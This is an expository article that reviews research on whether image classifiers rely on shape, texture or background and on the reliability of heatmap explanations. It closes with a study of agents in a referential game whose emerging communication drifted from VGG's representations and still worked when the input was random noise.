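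Shuffling 36 tiles also scrambles the global arrangement more thoroughly than shuffling nine, so the 28% reflects the loss of both local and global shape. Shuffling also adds false edges where the tiles meet. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge these artefacts and note that some newer training methods alter images in similar ways. Part of the improvement from 28% to 62% may therefore come from training on similarly altered images.

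They then applied the method to everyday, medical and satellite images, using a ResNet-50 and five datasets of each type. On everyday images, disrupting shape reduced performance by far the most, and removing texture or colour had little effect. Medical networks depended more on colour, except on chest X-rays, which have none. Reducing texture also lowered their performance moderately on tissue slides and blood cells, but hardly at all on retinal scans or skin lesions. Satellite networks lost the most performance when texture was reduced, and a good deal when colour was removed.

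These differences make sense given the tasks. A field or a residential district has no characteristic outline, so its texture is part of what makes the label correct and isn't spurious.

### A preference is not the same as a need

The two methods can give opposite results for the same model. Imagine a network that gives each class 2 points if the texture matches and 1.5 points if the shape matches, and picks the class with the most points. On an ordinary photograph of a cat, "cat" gets 3.5 points. If someone smooths away the fur, "cat" still gets 1.5 points and every other class gets none, so the network loses no accuracy. But on a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" gets 2 points and "cat" gets 1.5. The network picks the texture's class on every such image, so its shape bias is 0%.

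A conflict test shows which cue a model follows when shape and texture disagree, while a suppression test shows whether it can classify images using the other cues. A ResNet-50 can therefore have a shape bias of 22% and still keep 80% of its accuracy when texture is reduced. Burgert and colleagues draw this distinction when they write that a model may prefer a cue because it is salient, not because it is more predictive. Their suppression results show that these networks can work with much less texture, but not that they would follow shape over texture in a fair conflict, which would take better hybrid images to test.

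Which result matters more depends on whether texture is likely to be missing, as in images taken in fog, or misleading, as with an animal that has an unusual coat.

### Hybrids with shading

In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) made better hybrids from three-dimensional computer models of objects. They took 100 models in ten categories, such as elephants, butterflies and mugs, rendered each from 12 directions and covered it with each of 100 textures. The texture stayed inside the object and the background was black, which addresses one of Burgert and colleagues' objections. Half of the images kept the shading and the shadows that parts of the object cast on each other, and the other half were flat, so that only the outline conveyed the shape.

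The tests covered five networks: three versions of ResNet-50, a vision transformer, and Swin, a transformer that relates image squares within local windows. This table gives the average share of images that the networks classified by each cue.

| Images | Classified by shape | Classified by texture | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| Shaded | 46% | 19% | 35% |

Every network classified more images by shape than by texture when the images had shading, and all but Swin did so without it. Earlier hybrid images may have made networks look more dependent on texture than they are, partly because those images included little of the shape information that shading provides.

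Even so, people did far better, identifying the shape in 87% of flat images and 92% of shaded ones. Unlike the networks, they were told to go by shape in one block and by texture in another, but this slight difference in task cannot explain the gap. If all the networks' texture answers had counted as correct shape answers, all five networks would still have scored below the human 87%.

Shading also seems to help networks and people for different reasons. In a second experiment, shading made no significant difference to people's accuracy when an object faced them or stood in profile, but raised it from 85% to 94% when the object faced away. Shading raised networks' accuracy by 12 percentage points for the usual views and only 8 for the unusual ones. Cutler and colleagues conclude that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional structure, while networks use it as another surface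 pattern, which helps most when the picture resembles the training photographs.

The vision transformer had nevertheless encoded more about shape than it used. When Cutler and colleagues retrained only its final layer to classify by shape, its accuracy on shaded images rose from 62% to 97.7%. Most of these test images were also in the training data, so this figure overstates how well the network would classify new images. It classified 83.4% of the flat images correctly, and none of those were in the training data, though they showed the same 100 objects.

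### The same patches in another order

The tests so far measure shape against texture, or the effect of damaging shape. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) object that shape bias goes up whenever texture gets weaker. They wanted an absolute measure of how well a model uses the arrangement of parts.

Doshi and colleagues' *object anagrams* are pairs of images made from the same 16 square patches. The patches might show a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other. To make a pair, they used an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, the generator estimated the noise twice, once for each arrangement and the animal or object it was meant to show. They then moved the second estimate back into the first arrangement and added it to the first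 estimate, so the patches gradually came to fit both pictures.

A model gets credit only if it classifies both images of a pair correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 81, or about 1.2%. A model that relied only on the contents of the patches would have the same evidence for both images, so it could not get both right.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models. A vision transformer trained on labels got 23.6% of the pairs right, while SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on images and text, got 77.8%. The two had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (76.4% and 75.0%). These scores are lower than accuracy on single images would be, because a model must get both images in a pair right. If errors on the two images were independent, 23.6% of pairs would mean about 49% of single images, and 77.8% would mean about 88%. The best models came close to the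 human score. They were large transformers trained either without labels, such as DINOv2, or with text.

Networks limited to small squares scored near chance, which rules out that models were picking up clues at the seams between patches. Doshi and colleagues also restricted how a middle layer in one version of DINOv2 could combine patches. The score collapsed when the layer could combine each patch only with those up to two patches away, but hardly changed when it could combine each patch only with more distant ones. So the model was using long-range relations to get these pairs right.

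The correlation between the anagram score and shape bias was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Training on repainted images and training against adversarial examples both raised shape bias a great deal but had little or no effect on the anagram score. One would expect this if such training mostly weakens the use of texture, as in the made-up model above whose shape bias rose from 33% to 75%.

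### Silhouettes and broken contours

In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a comparison of people and more than 200 networks in *iScience*. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories, according to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). Some became plain black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur with no visible outline, or were filled with many small copies of an object, which kept its inner detail but destroyed its overall outline.

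None of the networks matched the human pattern across all conditions, and they consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette was left. Since this held across a range of networks, a single design or training method is unlikely to be the cause. But few training photographs look like a black silhouette, so the networks may have done worse because the images were unfamiliar, the same problem that led Geirhos and colleagues to build hybrids. A poor score also shows only that a network could not use the outline alone, not that it normally relies on texture.

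In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) traced the contours of everyday objects and replaced them with separate fragments, either short lines that followed the contour or dots that had no direction. The number of fragments ranged from 12% to 100% of the most that would fit. Fifty people and 1,038 networks then sorted the pictures into 12 categories, where random guessing would be right 8.3% of the time.

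People still got about half of the pictures right with only 35% of the fragments. In the curves Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted to their results, human accuracy rose from about 21% with the fewest fragments to 83% with the most. Unmodified pretrained networks rose from 7% to 15%. The unfamiliar style of picture caused some of the difficulty, since networks did better after the researchers trained a new final layer on 120 fragmented images. The retrained networks matched people on the hardest pictures, but reached only about 44% with all the fragments. Extra fragments helped people far more, presumably because people join them into a contour.

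Much of the difference between networks came from the amount of training data. Across all 1,038 networks, the correlation between accuracy and the number of training images was 0.81, while the type of network mattered relatively little. GPT-4o, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2024, came close to human accuracy without any extra training. Like people, most networks also did better with lines than with dots, and this difference grew with the size of the training set.

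*Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, a conference abstract by Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), is less hopeful. It describes an experiment with the same numbers of people and networks, and reports that all the networks performed far below people on the fragmented images. That count may exclude GPT-4o, since the 2025 paper lists it separately from the 1,038 networks. The interpretations are harder to reconcile, because the 2025 paper presents joining contours as a basis of object recognition. In the abstract, Herzog and colleagues note that networks recognise full-colour pictures perfectly without it, and ask whether recognising contours and recognising objects might be separate processes in people too.

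### Is "texture bias" the right name?

These studies mostly agree that image classifiers are worse than people at using global form. Networks trained in the ordinary way on labeled images do poorly on silhouettes, fragments and anagrams. The exceptions are models trained on very large collections, often with text or without any labels. Many widely used classifiers therefore cannot use global form, but this is not true of all networks.

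Geirhos and colleagues say networks rely on texture, but Burgert and colleagues say they rely on local shape. Cutler and colleagues found that most of the networks they tested leaned towards shape even on flat images, though much less than people did.

Part of this disagreement is over definitions. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, so a crowd of bottles counts as texture. Burgert and colleagues define texture as fine surface detail and count the contours of parts as shape. If a network labels a hybrid "bottle" because of the bottle necks scattered across it, the same behaviour is reliance on texture under the first definition and on local shape under the second.

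"Local bias" would describe the evidence better than "texture bias", and the distinction affects how worrying the behaviour is. A network that relies on a bottle's neck or a cat's ear is using conceptual features, even if it ignores how the parts fit together, whereas one that relies on the grain of the fur is using a low-level feature. The tests with shuffled tiles suggest that ordinary classifiers depend on parts a good deal, because destroying the parts lowered their accuracy much more than rearranging large pieces did.

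Comparisons with the brain raise a similar problem. Researchers often fit a simple formula that predicts brain activity from a network's internal responses to the same pictures, and take good predictions as a sign that the network and the brain recognise objects in similar ways. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) attributes the match to texture-like information that both represent. It notes that networks that recognise objects better do not reliably predict brain activity better. Geirhos and colleagues had already cited work from 2018 that traced the match to texture rather than contours. If this is right, a network can predict brain activity well without the sense of overall shape that people show when they name an object.

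### Shape bias and generalisation

Geirhos and colleagues argued that shape bias also makes networks more robust, since noise and weather disturb texture more than outlines. Their network trained on repainted images was more accurate than a normally trained one under most distortions, such as noise and low contrast, but less accurate under blur.

Their results on 15 common kinds of image damage are less clear. The normally trained ResNet-50 had an error score of 76.7, where lower is better. The network trained only on repainted images, which had a shape bias of 81%, scored 77.3, and the one trained on both ordinary and repainted images scored 69.3. Training only on repainted images had also lowered accuracy on undamaged photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%, which put that network at a disadvantage in this test. Still, a strong shape bias was not enough to improve the score, and the mixed training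 may have helped because it was more varied.

Later work has mostly weakened the case for a link between shape bias and generalisation. Burgert and colleagues cite Gavrikov and Keuper's *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) for the finding that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts how well a model generalises. They also cite evidence that training on repainted images can improve robustness for reasons other than shape.

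Direct measures of global form may be more useful. Doshi and colleagues found that models with high anagram scores also tended to resist noise better and to rely more on the object than on its background. Lonnqvist and colleagues found that networks with a stronger preference for lines over dots were more robust. They also trained networks to join contours, and these developed a stronger shape bias than networks trained specifically for shape. But the comparisons across existing models are only correlations. Networks trained on more data also had a stronger preference for lines, and the extra data alone could have made them more robust.

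## Tests of the object against its background

Silhouettes, hybrids and shuffled tiles show how a model uses an object's shape and texture, but not how much its answer depends on the background. To measure that, researchers replace or damage either the object or the background and leave the other unchanged.

### Swapping the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and fish, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. In one version of the test set, the new background came from the same class, so an insect was pasted onto the background from another insect photograph. In a second version, the background came from a random class. Pasting leaves rough edges in both versions, so the difference in accuracy between them mostly reflects the background rather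 than the editing.

A ResNet-50 trained only on the nine classes scored 89.9% with matching backgrounds and 75.6% with random ones, a gap of 14.3 points. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet scored 82.3% and 76.3%, a gap of 6 points. Xiao and colleagues describe the ImageNet-trained networks as less dependent on backgrounds, and could not explain why. But the two networks scored almost the same on random backgrounds, so the second network's smaller gap comes mostly from its lower score on matching backgrounds.

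The researchers also looked for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class instead of the object's. This worst-case figure depends on the number of backgrounds available to try. If each background caused this error on only 0.2% of objects, independently of the others, 1,000 backgrounds would be enough to cause it on about 86% of them. But some backgrounds had a far larger effect, and the most effective insect background made the network classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects.

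Training on random backgrounds removed most of the dependence on the background. A network trained this way was 17.3 points more accurate on random backgrounds than one trained on the original photographs, though it was less accurate on unedited images. The network trained on random backgrounds scored 15% when the object was missing, barely above the 11% expected from guessing. Networks trained on backgrounds alone scored 40% to 50%. Part of their accuracy may come from the size of the area where the object had been, which is a clue to the class.

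### Noise on the object or the background

A new background brings in new content, which may itself affect the network's prediction. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds, and Visual Attributes*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) instead kept the original picture and added random noise, testing each network with noise on the object only and on the background only. They hired workers to outline the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs from ten categories, including ships, birds and trucks.

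Let *a*_fg be the accuracy with noise on the object (the foreground), *a*_bg the accuracy with noise on the background, and *ā* the average of the two. Then

relative foreground sensitivity = (*a*_bg − *a*_fg) / (2 · min(*ā*, 1 − *ā*)).

The value is positive if noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does. The denominator is the largest gap possible for a network with that average accuracy. Suppose a network scores 90% with a noisy background and 70% with a noisy object, for an average of 80%. No score can exceed 100%, so two scores with this average can be at most 40 points apart (100% and 60%). The actual gap is 20 points, which gives a sensitivity of 20/40 = 0.5. A network that scores 60% and 40% also has a gap of 20 points, but its gap could have been 100 points, so its sensitivity is 0.2.

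Training against adversarial examples made ResNets more sensitive to the background relative to the object. Such training discourages the use of fragile pixel patterns, so a network can apparently lose one kind of spurious feature and rely more on another. Networks trained by matching pairs, as CLIP is, also tended to be more sensitive to the background relative to the object. For ships and birds, noise on the background often did more harm than noise on the object.

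Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the approach to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each class, they took the five internal units of an adversarially trained network that best predicted it. Workers judged whether the image regions that activated each unit belonged to the object. They classified 4,370 of the 5,000 class-unit pairs as "core", meaning part of the object, and 630 as spurious. *Core accuracy* is a model's accuracy when noise covers everything outside the core regions. EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4, two convolutional networks, differed by 0.37 points in ordinary accuracy but by 9.23 points in core accuracy.

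The results for transformers differ between the two studies. Singla and colleagues, using a score with the same formula, found an average of 0.23 for transformers and 0.41 for convolutional networks. CLIP's transformers scored lowest. Moayeri and colleagues found that transformers were sometimes less sensitive to the object than ResNets under weak noise, but became more sensitive to it as the noise increased. Singla and colleagues used fairly weak noise, which may explain some of the difference.

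Singla and colleagues reason that a model must use any region where adding noise lowers accuracy. This doesn't quite follow, because noise is also new content. Noise added over grass, for example, could lower the accuracy of a model that had ignored the grass.

### Pictures with only the spurious feature

A more direct test uses real photographs that contain the suspect feature but not the object. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, built a collection of these called Spurious ImageNet. They split a network's score for each class into components and inspected the training images that activated each component most. They found 322 spurious features in 230 classes. One component of "hummingbird" responded to bird feeders, and one of "freight car" responded to graffiti. For each of 100 features, they collected 75 photographs, such as feeders with no hummingbird.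 The networks classified some pictures of bees on a feeder as "hummingbird", even though "bee" was an available class.

The measure, AUC, is the probability that a random photograph of a real hummingbird gets a higher hummingbird score than a random photograph from the feeder set. An AUC of 1 means that the scores separate the two sets perfectly, and 0.5 means that they do no better than chance. Averaged over the 100 classes, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had an AUC of 0.630. ConvNeXt-L, a newer convolutional network, had 0.803 when trained only on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes, and 0.910 when first trained on a larger version of ImageNet with many more classes. Some of the spurious features, such as bird feeders, have their own labels in the larger version, so training on it pushes a network to distinguish them from the animals.

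These scores probably make the problem look more common than it is. Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph only if at least two of four chosen networks had already misclassified it. The collection therefore shows that such errors exist and lets researchers compare models, but it does not show how often an ordinary picture of a bird feeder causes an error.

### What later models changed

The early results came mainly from networks trained only on ImageNet. Training on larger datasets has reduced models' dependence on backgrounds but has not eliminated it. In tests by Neuhaus and colleagues, even models trained on billions of images paired with text did no better than the best models trained on the larger version of ImageNet.

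Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. They varied the degree of mismatch between object and background, rather than comparing only matching and mismatched backgrounds. They removed the original objects from 1,137 scenes, filled the holes and pasted in other objects. They then ranked the pairings by how much the classes of the old and new objects differed in the representations of ten trained classifiers.

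Accuracy fell in all 35 models as the mismatch grew, by about 9 to 19 points from the most similar pairings to the least similar. When the object was missing, six representative models named it 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. The steady decline depended on how the researchers measured mismatch, and distances based on word meanings gave differently shaped curves. On some backgrounds, mostly scenes of human life, accuracy rose with distance, and Bersch and colleagues don't know why.

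They also looked inside a vision transformer and found errors in which many of the image squares already pointed to the correct class. In 98.7% of these cases, the correct class was among the model's top five answers. A rule that sometimes replaced the top answer with the second-ranked one raised accuracy by 5.7 points, but the researchers measured this on the same images they had used to choose the rule. As in the Waterbirds experiments, the network did not always use the information it had encoded about the object.

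### Masked regions and controlled variants

Agarwal and colleagues found that CLIP's errors on unusual backgrounds were mostly confusions between similar animals. They then traced individual errors, which a fall in accuracy does not explain, by masking regions of the image. Their method groups the squares of an image by the similarity of their embeddings, so one group might cover a bird and another the water around it. It then blocks the transformer from using each group in turn and records how far the match between image and label falls. Masking inside the network avoids painting a black patch on the picture, which could itself affect the answer. They count an error as background-driven if the regions that support the wrong label lie mainly outside the object.

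Agarwal and colleagues also built COVAR, a set of controlled image variants. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a railway track and a kitchen. They then altered each of the 33,000 resulting images in 11 further ways, changing the object's size, viewpoint, position or rotation, or flipping or cropping the image. The full set has 396,000 images.

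The tests covered 18 versions of CLIP and its relative SigLIP. One original CLIP model's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower with new backgrounds than on the source photographs. Its accuracy hardly changed for three classes but fell by more than 50 points for three others. This table shows results for five of the models. The "background" columns give the percentage of errors that were background-driven.

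| CLIP model | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Background | Accuracy, size also changed | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, base size, 16-pixel squares | 52.2% | 15.6% | 25.0% | 33.9% |
| DataComp data, base size, 32-pixel squares | 55.8% | 23.6% | 24.2% | 50.7% |
| DataComp data, base size, 16-pixel squares | 55.7% | 14.2% | 27.2% | 30.5% |
| LAION data, "bigG" size | 61.6% | 17.8% | 33.5% | 32.7% |
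| DFN data, "huge" size, high resolution | 65.2% | 15.9% | 39.3% | 30.4% |

Changing the object's size roughly doubled the share of errors due to the background. A smaller object leaves less detail to recognise and more background to match. When only the background changed, nearly every model's largest source of error was still confusing similar classes.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that making models larger does not solve the problem, because the background causes about the same share of errors in large models as in small ones. But large models make fewer errors overall. With new backgrounds, background-driven errors affected about 7.5% of all images for the original model in the table and 5.5% for the "huge" one. When the object's size was changed as well, they affected about 25% and 18%. Model size may not be the reason for the improvement, because the models' training data also differed.

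The researchers also recommend smaller image squares. Results from the two DataComp models support this, but those from the original CLIP models support it less clearly. With new backgrounds, the CLIP version with 32-pixel squares had a slightly lower share of background-driven errors (14.0%) than the one with 16-pixel squares.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from the editing model, which can distort an object while moving it. A kitchen also contains other objects with ImageNet labels, so an answer counted as a background error may be the correct label for one of them.

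### Heatmaps

Agarwal and colleagues display their results as a *heatmap*, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of an image that matter most for an answer. Many other heatmap methods leave the image intact and calculate an importance score for every pixel, for example by tracing the network's output back through its layers. People often read such a map as showing where the model "looks".

Moayeri and colleagues' results already gave reason for caution about heatmaps. Their heatmaps overlapped with the objects to a similar degree across models, even though the noise tests showed large differences in the models' sensitivity to the objects.

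Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested the usual reading directly. They trained small convolutional networks to tell 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs, using three versions of the data. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the animal. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it didn't help. The third had no watermarks. The table gives each network's AUC, which here is the probability that the network gives a random dog a higher dog score than a random cat.

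| Watermark in training | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first network's score dropped when the watermark stopped predicting the answer, while the second network's score did not, so the first clearly relied on the watermark. If heatmaps show what a network relies on, the watermark should stand out much more in the first network's maps than in the second's.

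Clark and colleagues measured how much importance heatmaps gave the watermark by dividing the average importance of its pixels by the average importance of all pixels in the image. The watermark covered about 12% of the picture, so a ratio of 2 means about 24% of the total importance fell on it. They applied five common heatmap methods to the same test images with and without the watermark. The ratio was around 2 with the watermark and around 1 without it, whichever data the network had trained on. The watermark's presence in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether it had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%.

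The heatmaps therefore depended far more on what stood out in the image than on what the network had learned. They gave watermarks the most importance for networks that had never seen one in training. A simple edge-detection filter produced similar maps without using a trained network. When the researchers reversed the brightness scale of the same pictures, the networks classified them about as well as before, but three of the five heatmap methods gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. One of the three did so only for networks that had seen watermarks in training.

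A second experiment used overall lightness to separate animals from vehicles. The network that had learned to use lightness relied on it even more strongly, and its AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness stopped being informative. Yet four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brighter images than in darker ones, regardless of training. Only Deconvolution responded differently when lightness had been informative.

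Heatmaps have been a popular way to catch models using spurious features. In a well-known case from 2019, a heatmap highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses, and the watermark was indeed more common on horses than on cars. Clark and colleagues' results suggest that the map might have highlighted it anyway. Rejecting a network because of such a map would have been right for the first of their cat-and-dog networks and wrong for the other two. A map centred on the animal isn't reassuring either, since the animal may be the brightest or sharpest thing in the picture.

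A correct heatmap can still mislead, because a network may use a watermark to work out what lies underneath it without treating the watermark as evidence for either class. Masking a region gives better evidence that the answer depends on that region, because it tests the effect of changing the image, but it can't show that the dependence is harmful either.

Clark and colleagues tested only small convolutional networks and five methods at their default settings, so other combinations may do better. A safer check, shown in the first row of their table, is to break the suspected correlation in the test images and see whether performance falls.

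### When the background is good evidence

It is sometimes reasonable for a model to use the background. People use context too, especially when an object is blurred or partly hidden. Suppose cows are 20 times as common as moose in a certain pasture, and a blurred brown shape there fits a moose twice as well as a cow. The odds are still 10 to 1 that it is a cow. If a clear view fits a moose 1,000 times as well as a cow, the odds become 50 to 1 in favour of a moose, and a model that still answers "cow" is giving the pasture too much weight.

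Xiao and colleagues think the networks they tested rely on backgrounds more than people do, because most ImageNet objects are clear enough for people to recognise. However, they did not give people the same test. Even sensible use of context causes some extra mistakes when an experimenter makes the context misleading, so a drop in accuracy alone does not show that a model uses context badly.

Neuhaus and colleagues consider a feature a problem when it triggers an answer by itself. A feeder may reasonably make a model more confident that a small, blurred bird is a hummingbird, but it should not make the model report a hummingbird in a picture with no bird. This rule has exceptions. In an example from Singla and colleagues, the flame of a burning match is so bright that it hides the matchstick. Although the flame is not part of the stick, it is good evidence that one is there.

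Clark and colleagues emphasize whether the correlation will last. A photographer who mostly takes pictures of dogs may switch to cats, and their watermark then becomes a misleading sign of a dog. By contrast, a genetic condition might cause both a patient's symptoms and a visible change in a brain scan. The change doesn't cause the symptoms, but a model could still use it to predict the diagnosis in new patients, because the biology behind the correlation stays the same.

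## Agents that could communicate about random noise

Success in a referential game does not show what the agents' symbols refer to. To find out, Bouchacourt and Baroni compared the agents' internal representations with those of an image classifier, then replaced the photographs with random numbers.

### Two versions of the game

Both versions of the game come from Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*. They collected 100 ImageNet photographs for each of 463 everyday concepts, such as cat, apple and car. VGG, a convolutional network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, turned each photograph into an embedding of 4,096 numbers. The agents received these embeddings rather than the pixels.

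In each round, the sender converts the embeddings of the two photographs into shorter lists of 50 numbers, compares the lists, and gives each symbol in the vocabulary a probability of being sent. The receiver converts the photographs and the symbol into its own lists of 50 numbers, and tends to pick the photograph whose list best matches the symbol's.

In the first version, both agents get the same two photographs. They succeeded in 100% of test rounds and used 38 of the 100 available symbols. To see whether the symbols corresponded to concepts, Lazaridou and colleagues grouped objects by the symbol the sender used most often for them. They then calculated *purity*, the share of objects in their group's most common category, using 20 broad categories such as mammals and weapons. If one symbol covers six mammals and four vehicles, six of those ten objects count toward purity. Purity was 41%,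 compared with 18% for symbols assigned at random.

The symbols therefore had some connection to categories. But agents that see the same photographs can use any detail in them, such as a bright patch in one corner. To prevent this, the second version gave the agents different photographs of the same two concepts. If the target is a dog, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. A message about the bright patch should be useless, because the receiver's photograph probably has no such patch.

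The agents again reached 100%, and purity rose to 45%. Lazaridou and colleagues took this small increase as a sign that the agents now had to rely on general properties of the objects. But the purity expected by chance rose more, so the margin over chance fell from 23 points to 21. With a vocabulary of 10 symbols, the margin rose from 17 points to 19. Purity is therefore weak evidence that the second game produced more conceptual messages.

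### Comparing what two systems find similar

Bouchacourt and Baroni rebuilt both versions of the game and ran each 100 times, with different random starting weights. They counted a run as successful if the agents earned at least 80% of the possible reward. 96 runs of the same-image game succeeded, but only 19 of the different-image game did. Bouchacourt and Baroni do not explain why the different-image game was so much harder for their agents than for the original ones.

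They expected successful agents to preserve VGG's similarities between photographs, because VGG had learned to sort photographs by concept and the agents only had to tell different concepts apart. They tested this with *representational similarity analysis* (RSA). Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini had introduced the method to neuroscience in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) to compare brain activity with computer models. VGG describes a photograph with 4,096 numbers and an agent uses 50, and nobody knows which of VGG's numbers correspond to which of the agent's. RSA avoids this problem by comparing the similarities between photographs instead of the numbers.

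The method starts with a set of images and calculates the similarity of every pair in each system, here as the cosine between their embeddings. It then ranks the pairs from least to most similar, once for each system, and correlates the two rankings. If there are no ties, the score is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*m*(*m*² − 1)),

where *m* is the number of pairs and *d* is the difference between a pair's two ranks. A score of 1 means that both systems put the pairs in the same order, and −1 means that the orders are exactly opposite.

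A made-up example with three images, two of dogs and one of a chair, gives three pairs. The ranks are in brackets.

| Pair | VGG | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dog and second dog | 0.8 (3) | 0.3 (1) | 0.2 (1) |
| First dog and chair | 0.1 (1) | 0.6 (2) | 0.5 (2) |
| Second dog and chair | 0.2 (2) | 0.8 (3) | 0.6 (3) |

The sender and receiver rank the pairs identically, so their score is 1, even though their similarity values differ. Between VGG and the sender, the rank differences are 2, −1 and −1. Their squares add up to 6, so the score is 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. Despite their perfect score with each other, the sender and receiver both treat a dog and a chair as more alike than two dogs.

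### Agents that agreed with each other but not with VGG

Bouchacourt and Baroni calculated the scores on 4,610 new photographs, which form about 10.6 million pairs. The table gives the averages at the end of training.

| Game | Outcome | Runs | Sender and receiver | Sender and VGG | Receiver and VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same images | Success | 96 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Same images | Failure | 4 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
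| Different images | Success | 19 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Different images | Failure | 81 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

Successful agents agreed almost perfectly with each other but much less with VGG. In the same-image game, failed pairs stayed closer to VGG, which led Bouchacourt and Baroni to suggest that agents have to drift away from their input to communicate. In the different-image game, however, successful agents were slightly closer to VGG than failed ones, which does not fit this suggestion.

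Photographs of the same concept became less alike in the senders' representations. In VGG's embeddings, two such photographs were on average 1.94 standard deviations more similar than a typical pair. In the senders' representations, the figure fell to 0.57 after the same-image game and 1.07 after the different-image game. This is evidence against a harmless explanation for the drift, which is that agents might stop distinguishing between dogs if they never have to tell one from another. That would also change the ranking of pairs, but it would make photographs of the same concept more alike.

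The similarity of some pairs of photographs changed greatly. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in VGG, but −0.27 in one sender and −0.59 in its receiver. A photograph of a cabin in a field and one of a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in VGG and about 0.95 in both agents. These examples are not typical, because Bouchacourt and Baroni chose them from the pairs that had changed the most. On average, photographs of the same concept were still more alike in the agents' representations than other photographs, so the representations had kept some information about concepts.

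Similarity within broader categories, such as mammals or furniture, fell from 0.61 standard deviations above average to 0.30 in the same-image game but rose to 0.75 in the different-image game. The rise is one sign that the different-image game encouraged somewhat more general representations.

### What RSA scores can hide

The agents could have scored 0.33 and still kept most of the conceptual information in VGG's embeddings. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved that simple networks with two layers of weights can give the same outputs while representing their inputs very differently. In one example, they chose the weights of a network that placed items in a hierarchy so that its internal representations formed the shape of an elephant. The similarities between the items' representations then had nothing to do with the hierarchy, but the network still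 placed every item correctly.

RSA also gives more weight to features that vary a lot. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes pairs of networks that compute the same kind of complicated feature but can look less similar to each other than either does to a network that computes only simple features. An agent might likewise encode "animal" reliably in a few of its 50 numbers, while larger variations in the others determine the RSA score.

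High scores can also mislead. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2023) applied two very different mathematical transformations to the same made-up data. The similarities from the two transformations correlated strongly for a set of birds and bicycles, but weakly for a set of dogs and aeroplanes. The score of 0.98 therefore does not prove that the sender and receiver used the same features, although their success in the game shows that their codes were compatible.

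VGG is also an imperfect stand-in for human concepts. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* reports a correlation of only 0.55 between object similarities measured in people and in one version of VGG. An agent's representations could become less like VGG's and more like people's, but the avocado example suggests that this did not happen with these agents.

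Knowing what an agent represents is not enough to determine what its messages are about. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018) trained agents directly on the pixels of computer-generated scenes, each containing one coloured object. In one game, a probe could read the object's position from the sender's representation 89.4% of the time and its shape 47.1% of the time, where guessing would have been right 20% of the time. Yet the sender used only five messages, which sorted the objects perfectly by colour and conveyed neither position nor shape.

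### The noise test

Bouchacourt and Baroni suspected that their agents were comparing low-level properties of the photographs. If so, the agents should still be able to play when the input depicts nothing. To test this, they replaced each VGG embedding with 4,096 random numbers drawn from a bell curve and scaled each resulting vector to length 1, as they had done with the real embeddings. They did not train the agents further.

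The table shows how often the agents succeeded in each test. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training | Tested on same images | Tested on different images | Tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same images | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different images | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Each row describes one pair of agents, the best of the 100 runs. The tests were large enough to make the percentages precise for those agents, but the tests do not show how much other successful pairs would differ.

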